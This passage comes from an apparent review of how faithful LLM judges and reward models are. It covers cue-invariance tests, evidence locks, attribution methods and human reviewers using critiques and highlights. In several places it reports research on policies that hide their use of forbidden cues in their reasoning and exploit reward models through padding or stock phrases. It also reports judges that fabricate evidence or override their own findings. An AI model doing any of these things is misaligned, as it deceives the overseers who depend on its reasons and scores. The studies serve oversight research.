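Using a model to look for acknowledgments avoids the limits of keyword searches but adds another source of error. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured how often models' written reasoning openly adopted a position that a cue suggested. The rate was higher when the cue was explicit rather than implicit, and when it appeared in the user's message rather than in a tool's output. But a second grading model gave higher rates on the same reasoning for every model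 tested. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how and where the researchers presented the cue and which model graded the reasoning.

### Applying the test to pointers

Researchers can test whether a pointer depends on a cue, even though a pointer contains no reasons that could mention one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) did this with judges that identify the step where an AI agent went wrong. It used 311 runs of an agent that plays text-based games, each with one planted error. The benchmark's creators had planted the errors in a way that left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time without reading the text.

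Xu and Gao trained small models on the benchmark's labels. These judges found the faulty step in 99.7% to 100% of runs, about 41 points better than GPT-4.1, which had no such training. The researchers then filled in the missing reasoning after the error, leaving the error unchanged. The trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

The trained judges located errors with almost perfect accuracy, but they depended on where the reasoning stopped. When the stopping point changed, at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new last step. Most of the wrong answers pointed to other steps after the error. Xu and Gao also measured the loss of accuracy, because counting only the answers that moved to the new last step would have missed most of it.

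Any reward model trained to point to planted errors may learn to recognize signs that the errors were planted. A test set built the same way won't reveal the problem.

### Quoting evidence before choosing

If judges often choose first and justify the choice afterward, an obvious remedy is to make them collect evidence before they choose. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, tested a strict version of this idea on comparisons of two summaries of the same document. Their aim was cue invariance, which means that neither the verdict nor the explanation depends on an irrelevant cue. If $X$ is the text, $C$ the cue, $r$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation, this requires

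$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X],$$

where $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how much it praises detail.

The cues were labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older extractive program, which builds a summary from sentences in the document. There were five conditions:

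- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **Truth:** the judge sees the correct labels.
- **Flip:** the judge sees the labels the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the judge sees credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge gives a verdict with the wrong labels, then sees the correct ones and gives another.

In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, with the same content in different words. One label was therefore wrong even in the Truth condition, so Truth and Flip are best understood as opposite arrangements of the labels. A tie was usually the right verdict. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

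The researchers compared three protocols. In the baseline, the judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, it is told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, adds an evidence lock. The judge first writes a note on each summary for each of these criteria, quoting the passages that support it, and gives no verdict. The notes are then fixed. Next, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the total for summary $i$ is

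$$S_i = \sum_c w_c\, f_c(n_{i,c}),$$

where $n_{i,c}$ is the locked note on criterion $c$, $f_c$ is the score based on it, and $w_c$ is the criterion's weight. The summary with the higher total wins, and the final justification may refer only to the notes.

The table gives the range across five judges, one each from the Mistral, Zephyr, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

| | Plain verdict | Criteria, no lock | Evidence lock |
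|---|---|---|---|
| Ties when the judge saw no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts that changed after true labels replaced false ones | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward a summary padded with redundant text (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift toward a summary rewritten to sound confident (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echoed the padding, for example by praising detail | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

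Judges with an evidence lock were far more stable on every measure. Criteria without a lock did not reduce how often verdicts changed after the reveal, and they made judges more susceptible to padding and a confident tone than judges asked for a plain verdict. Criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a superficial preference, such as by treating padding as completeness or a confident tone as fluency.

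However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lock. The paper says the judge in the second protocol writes notes and scores before its verdict, but in the published prompt the verdict comes first and the explanation second. The third protocol adds quotations, numerical scores, the lock and writing before the verdict all at once, and any of these could have helped.

### Why the locked judges were so stable

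Much of the stability comes from ties, because a judge that calls nearly every pair a tie has few preferences for a label to reverse. The scoring itself may produce ties, since two similar summaries can easily get the same total on four coarse scales. Ties were usually correct here, so this judge is an improvement over one that always picks a side. But a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly stable and useless for training. Pairs in which the worse summary carries the more flattering label would be a harder test, because the judge would have to prefer the summary with the less flattering label.

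The 76% to 85% figure for plain verdicts is also hard to interpret. Mistral picked the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, whether it was given the wrong labels or the correct ones. But when it was given the wrong labels first and the correct ones afterward, it changed 76% of its verdicts. Assuming these results come from the same pairs, the correct labels alone can't explain the changes, because Mistral always picked the first summary when it had those labels from the start. Zephyr's results have the same pattern. The judges may have revised their answers because they were corrected and asked again, whatever the labels were.

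This could affect locked judges too. Gemma called 92% of pairs a tie under the wrong labels, so at most 8% of its verdicts started as preferences. But 22% changed after the reveal, so at least 14% went from a tie to a preference.

The explanation measures also have problems. When the labels changed but the verdict did not, the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). Texts with no measured similarity would score 0.5, so explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score well below that. There seems to be an error in the measure or in how the paper reports it.

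Finally, the study tested only five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on one task, and reported no confidence intervals. Its results are a good reason to test evidence locks on stronger judges, but they don't show that the locks will work as well there.

### Whether evidence first means faithful reasons

Other studies have found benefits from putting reasons or evidence before the score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes six rounds of trying to make a judge's ratings of 54 code repositories match reference ratings. Rewriting the instructions in rounds two to five didn't help. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its rationale before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five repositories over the previous round but only three over the first. The reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories came from a model. *From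 Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that removing the evidence requirement from a scoring procedure made its scores less accurate. But neither study tested whether the rationale or evidence caused the score.

Writing out reasons also doesn't reliably protect a judge from cues. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 185,271 scores from eight judges on 20 fixed texts. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and included a low earlier score that the researchers had chosen at random. Seven judges then gave lower scores, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average drop was 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a follow-up with one judge and one task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the extra information reduced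 the effect.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges better evidence than quotations. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether AI agents had completed tasks. The researchers recorded each judge's majority verdict over three runs, then repeated the runs with a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts.

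In one case, a judge queried a database and confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 rows as instructed, but failed the agent anyway in deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues had another model compare the runs with and without the expert's note. It classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals, and 75% of those by a Claude Opus judge, as cases where the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then overrode it. Smaller judges also invented evidence or stopped investigating too early.

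The note had much more effect when it was worded as a claim that a problem existed than as a request to check for it. When it named a source but made no claim, it had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Deferring to an expert is sometimes reasonable, but these judges had direct evidence that the expert was wrong.

So collecting evidence first doesn't guarantee that the verdict will depend on it, but it can still help a reviewer. A reviewer who reads that all 200 rows were copied and then sees a failing verdict can spot the contradiction, which wouldn't be visible from a score alone.

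An evidence lock is meant to prevent this kind of override by requiring the scores to follow from the notes, but it doesn't control how the judge chooses what to note. In the prompt that Tapwal and colleagues published, the summaries are still labeled when the judge selects its quotations. Suppose a judge favors whichever summary is labeled as written by a language model. It could quote that summary's clearest sentence and the other's clumsiest one, then give scores that follow from those notes. The label would have decided the result even though every quotation was accurate.

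Swapping the labels would expose this judge, because its quotations and verdict would change, but it would miss a judge that selects quotations to favor the longer response, since the swap doesn't affect length. Tapwal and colleagues accordingly describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. If a verdict changes with an irrelevant label, that contradicts a rationale based only on the text. An unchanged verdict is evidence only about that label. To show that a quoted passage mattered, researchers have to change the passage itself.

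## Computing which parts of a response drive a score

A reward model that returns only a number doesn't show which parts of a response led to the score or explain why. But anyone who can run the model can change parts of the response, score it again, and use the results to compute an attribution, which assigns each passage a share of the score. This works on a reward model that has already been trained, and it requires no span labels or explanations from a judge. However, different calculations can give the same passage very different shares.

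### Removing a passage and scoring the rest

The simplest method is deletion, or occlusion. An engineer removes or masks one part of the response, scores what is left, and records the change in score. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method doesn't require access to the model's gradients, so it works even on a model that outsiders can only query.

Deletion can also test a pointer from any other source. If $y$ is the response to a prompt $x$ and $M$ is the marked part, the pointer's comprehensiveness is the drop in score when someone removes that part:

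$$\text{comprehensiveness} = r(x, y) - r(x, y \setminus M).$$

Sufficiency is how much of the score the marked part keeps alone. Since the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, this needs a baseline, such as the score $r_0$ of an empty response:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{r(x, M) - r_0}{r(x, y) - r_0}.$$

In an invented example, a response scores 2.0 and the pointer marks the sentence that answers the question, but the score comes mainly from a decorative list. Removing only the sentence lowers the score to 1.8, while removing only the list lowers it to 0.9. The pointer's comprehensiveness is therefore 0.2, while a pointer to the list would have had 1.1. If an empty response scores 0, the sentence alone 0.3 and the list alone 1.2, the sentence's sufficiency is 15% and the list's is 60%.

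A tester who removed only the marked sentence would have seen the score fall and might have called the pointer faithful. The test needs a comparison with unmarked passages, preferably of similar length, because if a model rewards length, removing any long passage will lower the score.

### Shapley values

Deletion can miss a cause. Suppose a reward model adds one point to any response that cites a source, and nothing for further citations. If a response has two citations, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so deletion assigns each a value of zero even though together they add a point.

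Shapley values solve this problem because they are computed from every combination of parts. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players. A part's Shapley value is the average amount the score rises when that part is added, if the parts are added to an empty response in random order. In the example, the score rises by one point when the first citation is added. Each citation is added first half the time, so each has a value of 0.5.

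If $v(S)$ is the score of a response containing only the parts in $S$, the value of part $i$ out of $N$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ arrive before $i$.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, work through a toy example with the response "I like apples". They mask every combination of words and assume these scores:

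| Words left | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I like | 0.9 |
| I apples | 1.3 |
| like apples | 1.7 |
| I like apples | 2.1 |

Three words can be added in six orders. "I" comes first in two of them and raises the score by 0.3 each time. It comes second in two more, adding 0.4 after "like" and 0.1 after "apples". In the remaining two it comes third and adds 0.4 each time. The average is $1.9/6$, or about 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples", and before rounding the three values add up to the full score of 2.1. Deleting each word on its own would instead give 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which add up to 2.4.

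Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full score and the empty one, but the averaging loses information. Two citations that earn one point between them can do so in three ways:

| How the citations earn the point | Lost by deleting one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half a point | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only both together count | 1 | 0.5 |

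A developer who wants to know what a policy could exploit needs to tell these cases apart, because in the top row a single worthless citation gets the full bonus. Shapley values alone can't distinguish the cases, but combining them with deletion can.

The other problem is that computing exact values requires scoring every combination of parts, which means more than a million versions of a response with 20 sentences. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of parts by using phrases or whole sentences instead of tokens. It also approximates the values by grouping the parts. When valuing one part, it keeps or removes each of the other groups as a whole.

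### Using the values as training rewards

Koo and colleagues used these values to give a policy a reward for each token instead of one reward at the end. They did not compute them for human reviewers.

Their method first puts the values through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For "I like apples", the shares would be 21%, 29% and 50%. The method then divides the response's reward according to these shares and mixes the result with the ordinary reward. Koo and colleagues chose the mixture by running 25 short training trials with Bayesian optimization, which picks each new trial based on the results of earlier ones.

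The softmax preserves the ranking of the tokens' contributions but discards their signs. A token that lowered the score of a well-rated response still receives a small positive reward, so a reviewer could not tell from these rewards that it had hurt the score.

The effects on training were mixed. With Shapley values and a hand-picked mixture, the policy beat the model it started from in 54.0% of comparisons on one dataset, against 48.7% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward. On the other dataset, the ordinary reward did better, at 57.6% against 53.8%. The best result on that dataset, 64.8%, came from an optimized mixture of Shapley values and LIME, a related method that fits a simple linear formula to the scores of masked responses. Adding the reward model's attention weights as a third source lowered the win rate to 59.6%, perhaps because 25 trials were too few to find a good mixture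 of so many sources.

In one response that Koo and colleagues examined closely, almost every method attributed a large share of the score to the token that ends the response. They suspect this is because the reward model learned to produce its score there. That attribution may well be faithful to how the model computes its score, but it is useless to a reviewer.

Cao and colleagues also trained policies on Shapley values, and these policies reached higher rewards sooner than those trained on the ordinary reward. They prove that dividing the reward this way doesn't change which policy is best. This guarantee is useful if the reward model is sound, but it also means dividing the reward can't remove an exploit. If a decorative list earns 1.1 points, the best policy still writes the list, and placing the reward directly on the list may teach the policy to write it faster.

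### Gradients

Gradients are a much cheaper way to get a value for every token. A reward model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in those numbers. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use gradients to estimate what would happen if a "null" token with little meaning replaced token $i$:

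$$\mathcal{I}_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top}\,(e_i - e_\varnothing),$$

where $R$ is the score, $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ is the null token's. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model give the estimates for all tokens at once.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the real token and the null one. When either of two citations earns the full bonus, the score is flat near the original response, so the gradient, like deletion, misses both citations. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. The resulting values add up to the difference in score between the two inputs, and the method would give half a point to each of two interchangeable citations.

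*The Attribution Contract* also shows that an attribution depends on which score it explains, which parts may change and which stay fixed. For reward models, "Why did this response score 2.0?" and "Why did it beat the other response?" may therefore have different answers. If the prompt stays fixed, an attribution can't assign any of the score to the user's mistaken suggestion, even when the score depends on the response agreeing with it.

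The choice of null token matters too. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to divide each step's score from a process reward model among the step's tokens, then trained a policy on the result. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks depended on the replacement:

| Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
| All zeros | 51.4% |
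| Marker that ends a turn | 50.3% |
| No division among tokens | 50.6% |

Inserting the end-of-turn marker eliminated the whole benefit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the marker adds information instead of removing it, because it signals a finished response, which is what the reward model has learned to judge.

These accuracies are also weak evidence that the estimates are faithful. The best version ignored the sign of each estimate, so in a low-scoring step, a token that raised the score could receive as large a penalty as one that lowered it. A version that used the signs reached only 52.6%. The unsigned version was better for training, but it would be worse for showing a reviewer which tokens lowered the score.

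### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set out two conditions that an attribution has to meet to be faithful. The first is agreement, which means that the attribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal state. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the output and $\Delta$ is the observed one, agreement requires

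$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. The second is validity, which means that the model's training prepared it for the changed inputs or states used in the test.

Checking an attribution against score changes is a stricter test when those changes weren't used to compute it. In the invented example, deleting the sentence lowers the score by 0.2, and deleting the list lowers it by 1.1. Repeating either deletion tests nothing, because the attribution was computed from those same drops. But the two values add up to 1.3, which predicts a score of 0.7 with both parts removed. If the score is actually 0.1, the parts interact, and their separate values poorly predict their combined effect.

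Deleting a passage to measure its effect on the score often gives invalid results, because developers train reward models mostly on complete responses. Deletion can leave a paragraph that begins "For this reason" with no reason before it, and the score may then fall because the text is broken rather than because the missing passage had raised it. Shapley values make this worse, since most of the combinations they use are missing several parts. Cao and colleagues fill the gaps with blank spaces, and Koo and colleagues use masks, but an ordinary reward model was probably trained on few responses like these either.

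According to Madsen and colleagues, gradient methods don't need to create strange text, but the sensitivity to tiny changes that they measure may not match the effect of removing a whole word.

They propose training models on inputs with missing parts. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked tokens, so inputs with masked tokens resemble its training data. Steerling-8B isn't a reward model, but a developer could train a reward model on partly masked responses for the same reason.

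Strange inputs are still worth testing to find exploits, because a policy in training can also write text unlike anything the reward model has seen. But how the reward model scores broken text doesn't explain the original response's score.

### When contributions and causes disagree

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared attribution with intervention inside two production reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. The parts in this experiment are components of the network, not words in the response. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Every block adds something to a running total at the last token, and the final layer turns this total into a score. The score therefore splits into a sum,

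$$r = w^{\top}h_0 + \sum_{c=1}^{64} w^{\top}h_c + b,$$

where $h_0$ is the starting embedding, $h_c$ is what block $c$ adds, and $w$ and $b$ belong to the final layer. The term $w^{\top}h_c$ is the block's linear attribution.

Nadaf measured causal importance with activation patching. The model processes the preferred response, but one block's output is replaced with that block's output from a run on the rejected response. The resulting change in the score is the block's patching effect. Nadaf then ranked the 64 blocks by the size of their attributions and again by the size of their patching effects. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings would have one near 0.

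| Type of preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Linear attribution did not predict causal importance in either model. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLP blocks in the last three layers had the largest attributions but patching effects close to zero. The largest patching effects were in the first two layers. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can compensate for a change to a late block, but nothing later in the network can compensate for damage to an early one.

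The evidence is thin because each correlation comes from a single preference pair. Some disagreement between the two measures is also to be expected, since an attribution includes only what a block adds directly to the total, while patching an early block changes the input to every later block.

Patching may have its own validity problem. Replacing the first MLP block's output in the Skywork pair changed the score by 30.3 points, although preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness set differed by an average of only 6.4. A change that large suggests the swap put the model into a state that neither response would produce. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that a component's patching effect also depends on the states of other components. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, this made some components look unimportant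 and exaggerated the importance of others.

These results show that a formula can divide a score exactly and still fail to predict what happens when someone intervenes, but they don't show that attributions to words or sentences are unfaithful. Skipping the intervention is tempting because attribution took about 10 seconds per pair and patching all the blocks took about 30 minutes. Nadaf recommends using attribution to explore a model and patching to support causal claims.

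### Explaining scores by features

Another approach is to build the explanation into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a small number of active "features" chosen from thousands. Their reward model, SARM, computes its score as

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

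where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. SARM uses nothing else to compute the score, so a list of active features and their weights is faithful to this last step by construction.

In a test of this, changing the weight of one safety-related feature raised scores for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed other scores. The 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model nearly twice its size, so the design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

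The weak point is the feature descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote after reading passages that activated each feature. It described one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", but the examples for that feature include a stock closing line inviting further questions. If that line reliably activates the feature, a policy could earn the reward meant for ethical considerations by adding the line, and a reviewer who read only the description would not suspect it.

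Like an ordinary reward model, SARM uses only the internal state at the last token, so it can indicate that a response seems harmful but not which sentence is responsible. This makes it less useful for checking a particular passage but more useful for judging qualities of the whole response, such as tone.

Sparse features can also explain existing reward models. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features that differ sharply between chosen and rejected responses, then has GPT-4o rate how relevant each one is to safety. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) starts with reasoning steps that people have labeled as normal or as reward hacking, finds the features that separate the two groups, and corrects the score for their influence. A feature can accompany reward hacking without causing the high score, so correcting for it is a more informative test than comparing the two groups.

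### Rewriting instead of deleting

Rewriting a response avoids the broken text that deletion leaves behind. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4o rewrite a pair of responses along 15 attributes, such as correctness, neutrality and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words, then changes the response mainly around them. It makes the preferred response worse or the rejected one better, and the reward model scores the result. If the preference flips, that attribute was important to the choice.

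In one comparison, a user asked about betting on dog fights, and the reward model preferred a response that avoided the question. Making this response more harmful or less relevant flipped the preference, as a developer would hope. But making it disrespectful to the user raised its score. The reward models in the main experiments had at most 1.4 billion parameters, but the researchers also found a preference for disrespectful rewrites in models with 8 billion.

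The method can reveal different reasons behind the same preference. Two reward models both preferred a response that protected the owner of a phone number. One changed its preference when the response became less appropriate, relevant or assertive, while the other kept its preference in all three cases. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. That seems generous, because the second model also kept its preference when GPT-4o made the response more harmful.

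Rewrites don't always flip a preference. On two datasets of short responses, they produced flips in both directions for 69% and 80% of pairs, but on a dataset of much longer responses, for only 33%. Rewrites also rarely change just one thing. A less neutral answer may also be longer or more confident, so a developer should confirm any surprising result with several different rewrites.

### Giving the reward model an attribution

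Attribution can also help a reward model detect misleading explanations from a policy. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studies policies that write out their reasoning before they answer. A reward model receives only the text, so it can't detect whether the reasoning describes how the policy reached its answer.

They built two settings in which the prompt contains a useful cue and an instruction not to use it. In Math Book, the policy answers an algebra question, and the prompt includes a worked solution. In BiasQA, it chooses "his" or "her" to complete a sentence that mentions a person's profession, and the instruction tells it not to rely on stereotypes.

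The reward model gave high scores to correct Math Book answers but penalized those that mentioned using the solutions. A policy could therefore score highest by using the solutions without mentioning them. The effect of such incentives was clearest on BiasQA, where having the reward model pick the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, but raised the share of responses that acknowledged the cue only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

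To detect hidden use of the cue, the researchers ran the policy again without it, much as other researchers change labels to test judges. If the answer changed, they added a disclaimer to the original response stating that the policy had used the cue, and the reward model scored the result.

They tried two rules for adding the disclaimer. The broad rule added it whenever the answer changed. The narrow rule added it only when the original answer was correct (in Math Book) or stereotypical (in BiasQA) and the new one wasn't. They used the resulting scores to choose the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, and trained the policy to prefer the best. The table shows how often the policy's explanations were misleading when a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the scores.

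| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary scores | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Disclaimer, broad rule | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Disclaimer, narrow rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The disclaimers worked well in BiasQA, where they roughly halved the rate produced by ordinary scores. In Math Book, the narrow rule helped a little and the broad rule didn't help. A policy's answer to a hard algebra question can change between runs by chance, so the broad rule probably added many false disclaimers.

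The researchers counted an explanation as misleading if it didn't mention the cue and the answer was correct or stereotypical only when the cue was present. This definition is close to the narrow rule, so the measure may favor that method. The approach also requires a developer to know which cue to remove and to have a reward model that penalizes the admission. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models could find and remove sensitive cues automatically, but a developer would still have to list the kinds of cue to look for.

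## How human reviewers use evidence, highlights and critiques

Tests with cues and attributions can show whether a pointer is faithful, but finding out whether it helps a reviewer requires experiments with people. Some experiments gave reviewers critiques or highlights, which mark the parts of an output that a model flags as wrong. Others gave them outside evidence, such as a quotation from a medical website, which lets a reviewer check a claim without relying on the model's judgment.

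### Critiques and invented bugs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques. The critiques were meant to help people find flaws in topic-based summaries, according to *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024). In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that people would rate highly.

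CriticGPT quotes parts of an answer and writes a comment on each one. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir", and it checked whether each file's path started with that folder's name. CriticGPT wrote that someone could get past this check by giving another folder a similar name.

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them, so that the bugs would be difficult to find but their locations would be known. Contractors from the same pool also reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

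Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often rewrote them or added new ones. The edited critiques covered serious problems more fully than critiques by unassisted contractors, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the unassisted contractors' critiques, so the contractors who edited had left in some of the model's mistakes.

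A critic that makes more claims is more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$R + \lambda h,$$

where $R$ is a reward model's score for the critique, $h$ is the number of passages it quotes, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique scores 1.5 and quotes two passages, while another scores 0.9 and quotes five. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the short critique wins. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they are 2.1 and 2.4, and the long one wins. The researchers did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

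They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this difference may come from which answers the critic flagged rather than from the critiques themselves.

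These results are good evidence that critiques help people find bugs, but they don't show how much identifying the location helps, because nobody received the comments without the quotations. The code samples were also short. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can extend across many lines and be hard to localize, and they did not study such cases.

### Highlights for translators

A highlight marks a location without giving a reason. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with 24 professional translators who corrected Italian or Dutch machine translations of English social media posts and biomedical abstracts.

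Six translators worked without highlights. Another six saw highlights on text that at least two of three other professionals had edited. A third group saw highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on human error annotations, and the last group saw highlights where the translation model's uncertainty was high.

The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers and reversed meanings. After the editing, other translators marked the remaining errors in a random sample of 148 text segments. This sample had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch before editing.

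| | No highlights | Human edits | XCOMET | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | None | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors fixed | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors left, Italian (average) | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left, Dutch (average) | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Translators with highlights fixed more of the planted errors, but those with uncertainty highlights still left four in ten uncorrected, even though the highlights covered every one. For one planted error, the researchers removed the negation from a sentence reporting no significant differences between groups. Half of the translators without highlights fixed it, compared with a third of those whose uncertainty highlights marked it. Because the error was a missing word, a highlight could only mark the text around it.

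The results for ordinary errors are much less consistent. Highlights based on human edits were associated with far fewer major errors in Italian but more in Dutch, and uncertainty highlights showed the opposite pattern. Each average comes from only three translators, so individual differences could explain much of the variation.

A reviewer who trusts highlights might stop reading the rest of the text. Dutch translators did seem to shift their attention. In social media posts, those who saw highlights changed 7% to 11% of the characters outside the various highlights, while those who didn't see them changed 15% to 17% of the same text. Italian translators who saw highlights instead edited more everywhere, changing 13% to 18% of the unmarked characters in social media posts, compared with 4% to 7% for those who didn't see them.

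Some edits are a matter of taste, so fewer edits don't necessarily mean more missed errors. The planted errors give a more direct test. XCOMET highlighted six of them in both languages, and translators who saw its highlights fixed 78% of these, compared with 61% for translators without highlights. It missed three others in both languages, and translators with highlights fixed 36% of those, compared with 39% for translators without. The highlights seem to have helped when they marked an error and done little harm when they missed one, but three missed errors are too few to rule out significant harm.

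Highlights may also make people more alert in general. The highlights based on human edits missed a wrong acronym in both languages, but translators using them still fixed it 58% of the time, while nobody without highlights did. In the Dutch version, a second wrong acronym in the same segment was highlighted, and that highlight may have drawn attention to the first. No group saw randomly placed highlights, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of well-placed highlights from that of a general reminder to look carefully.

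Highlights did not consistently save time either. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed in a later task without them. On biomedical texts, about two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, about two-thirds were faster, some three times as fast. The researchers suggest that translators slow down to check the terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly fix an awkward phrase. This may also help explain why marked tokens saved annotators so much time in the *TLDR* study, since they could probably check errors in image descriptions easily by looking at the image.

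Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors, although the results for planted errors suggest otherwise. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Highlights based on human edits seemed no more useful to the translators than automated ones, so locating errors more accurately may not be enough to make people value a tool.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

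In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people evidence from outside the output they were judging. Their study at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers tested whether less specialized raters could reach the same verdicts.

The raters' assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave its verdicts. A program confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that produced this verdict.

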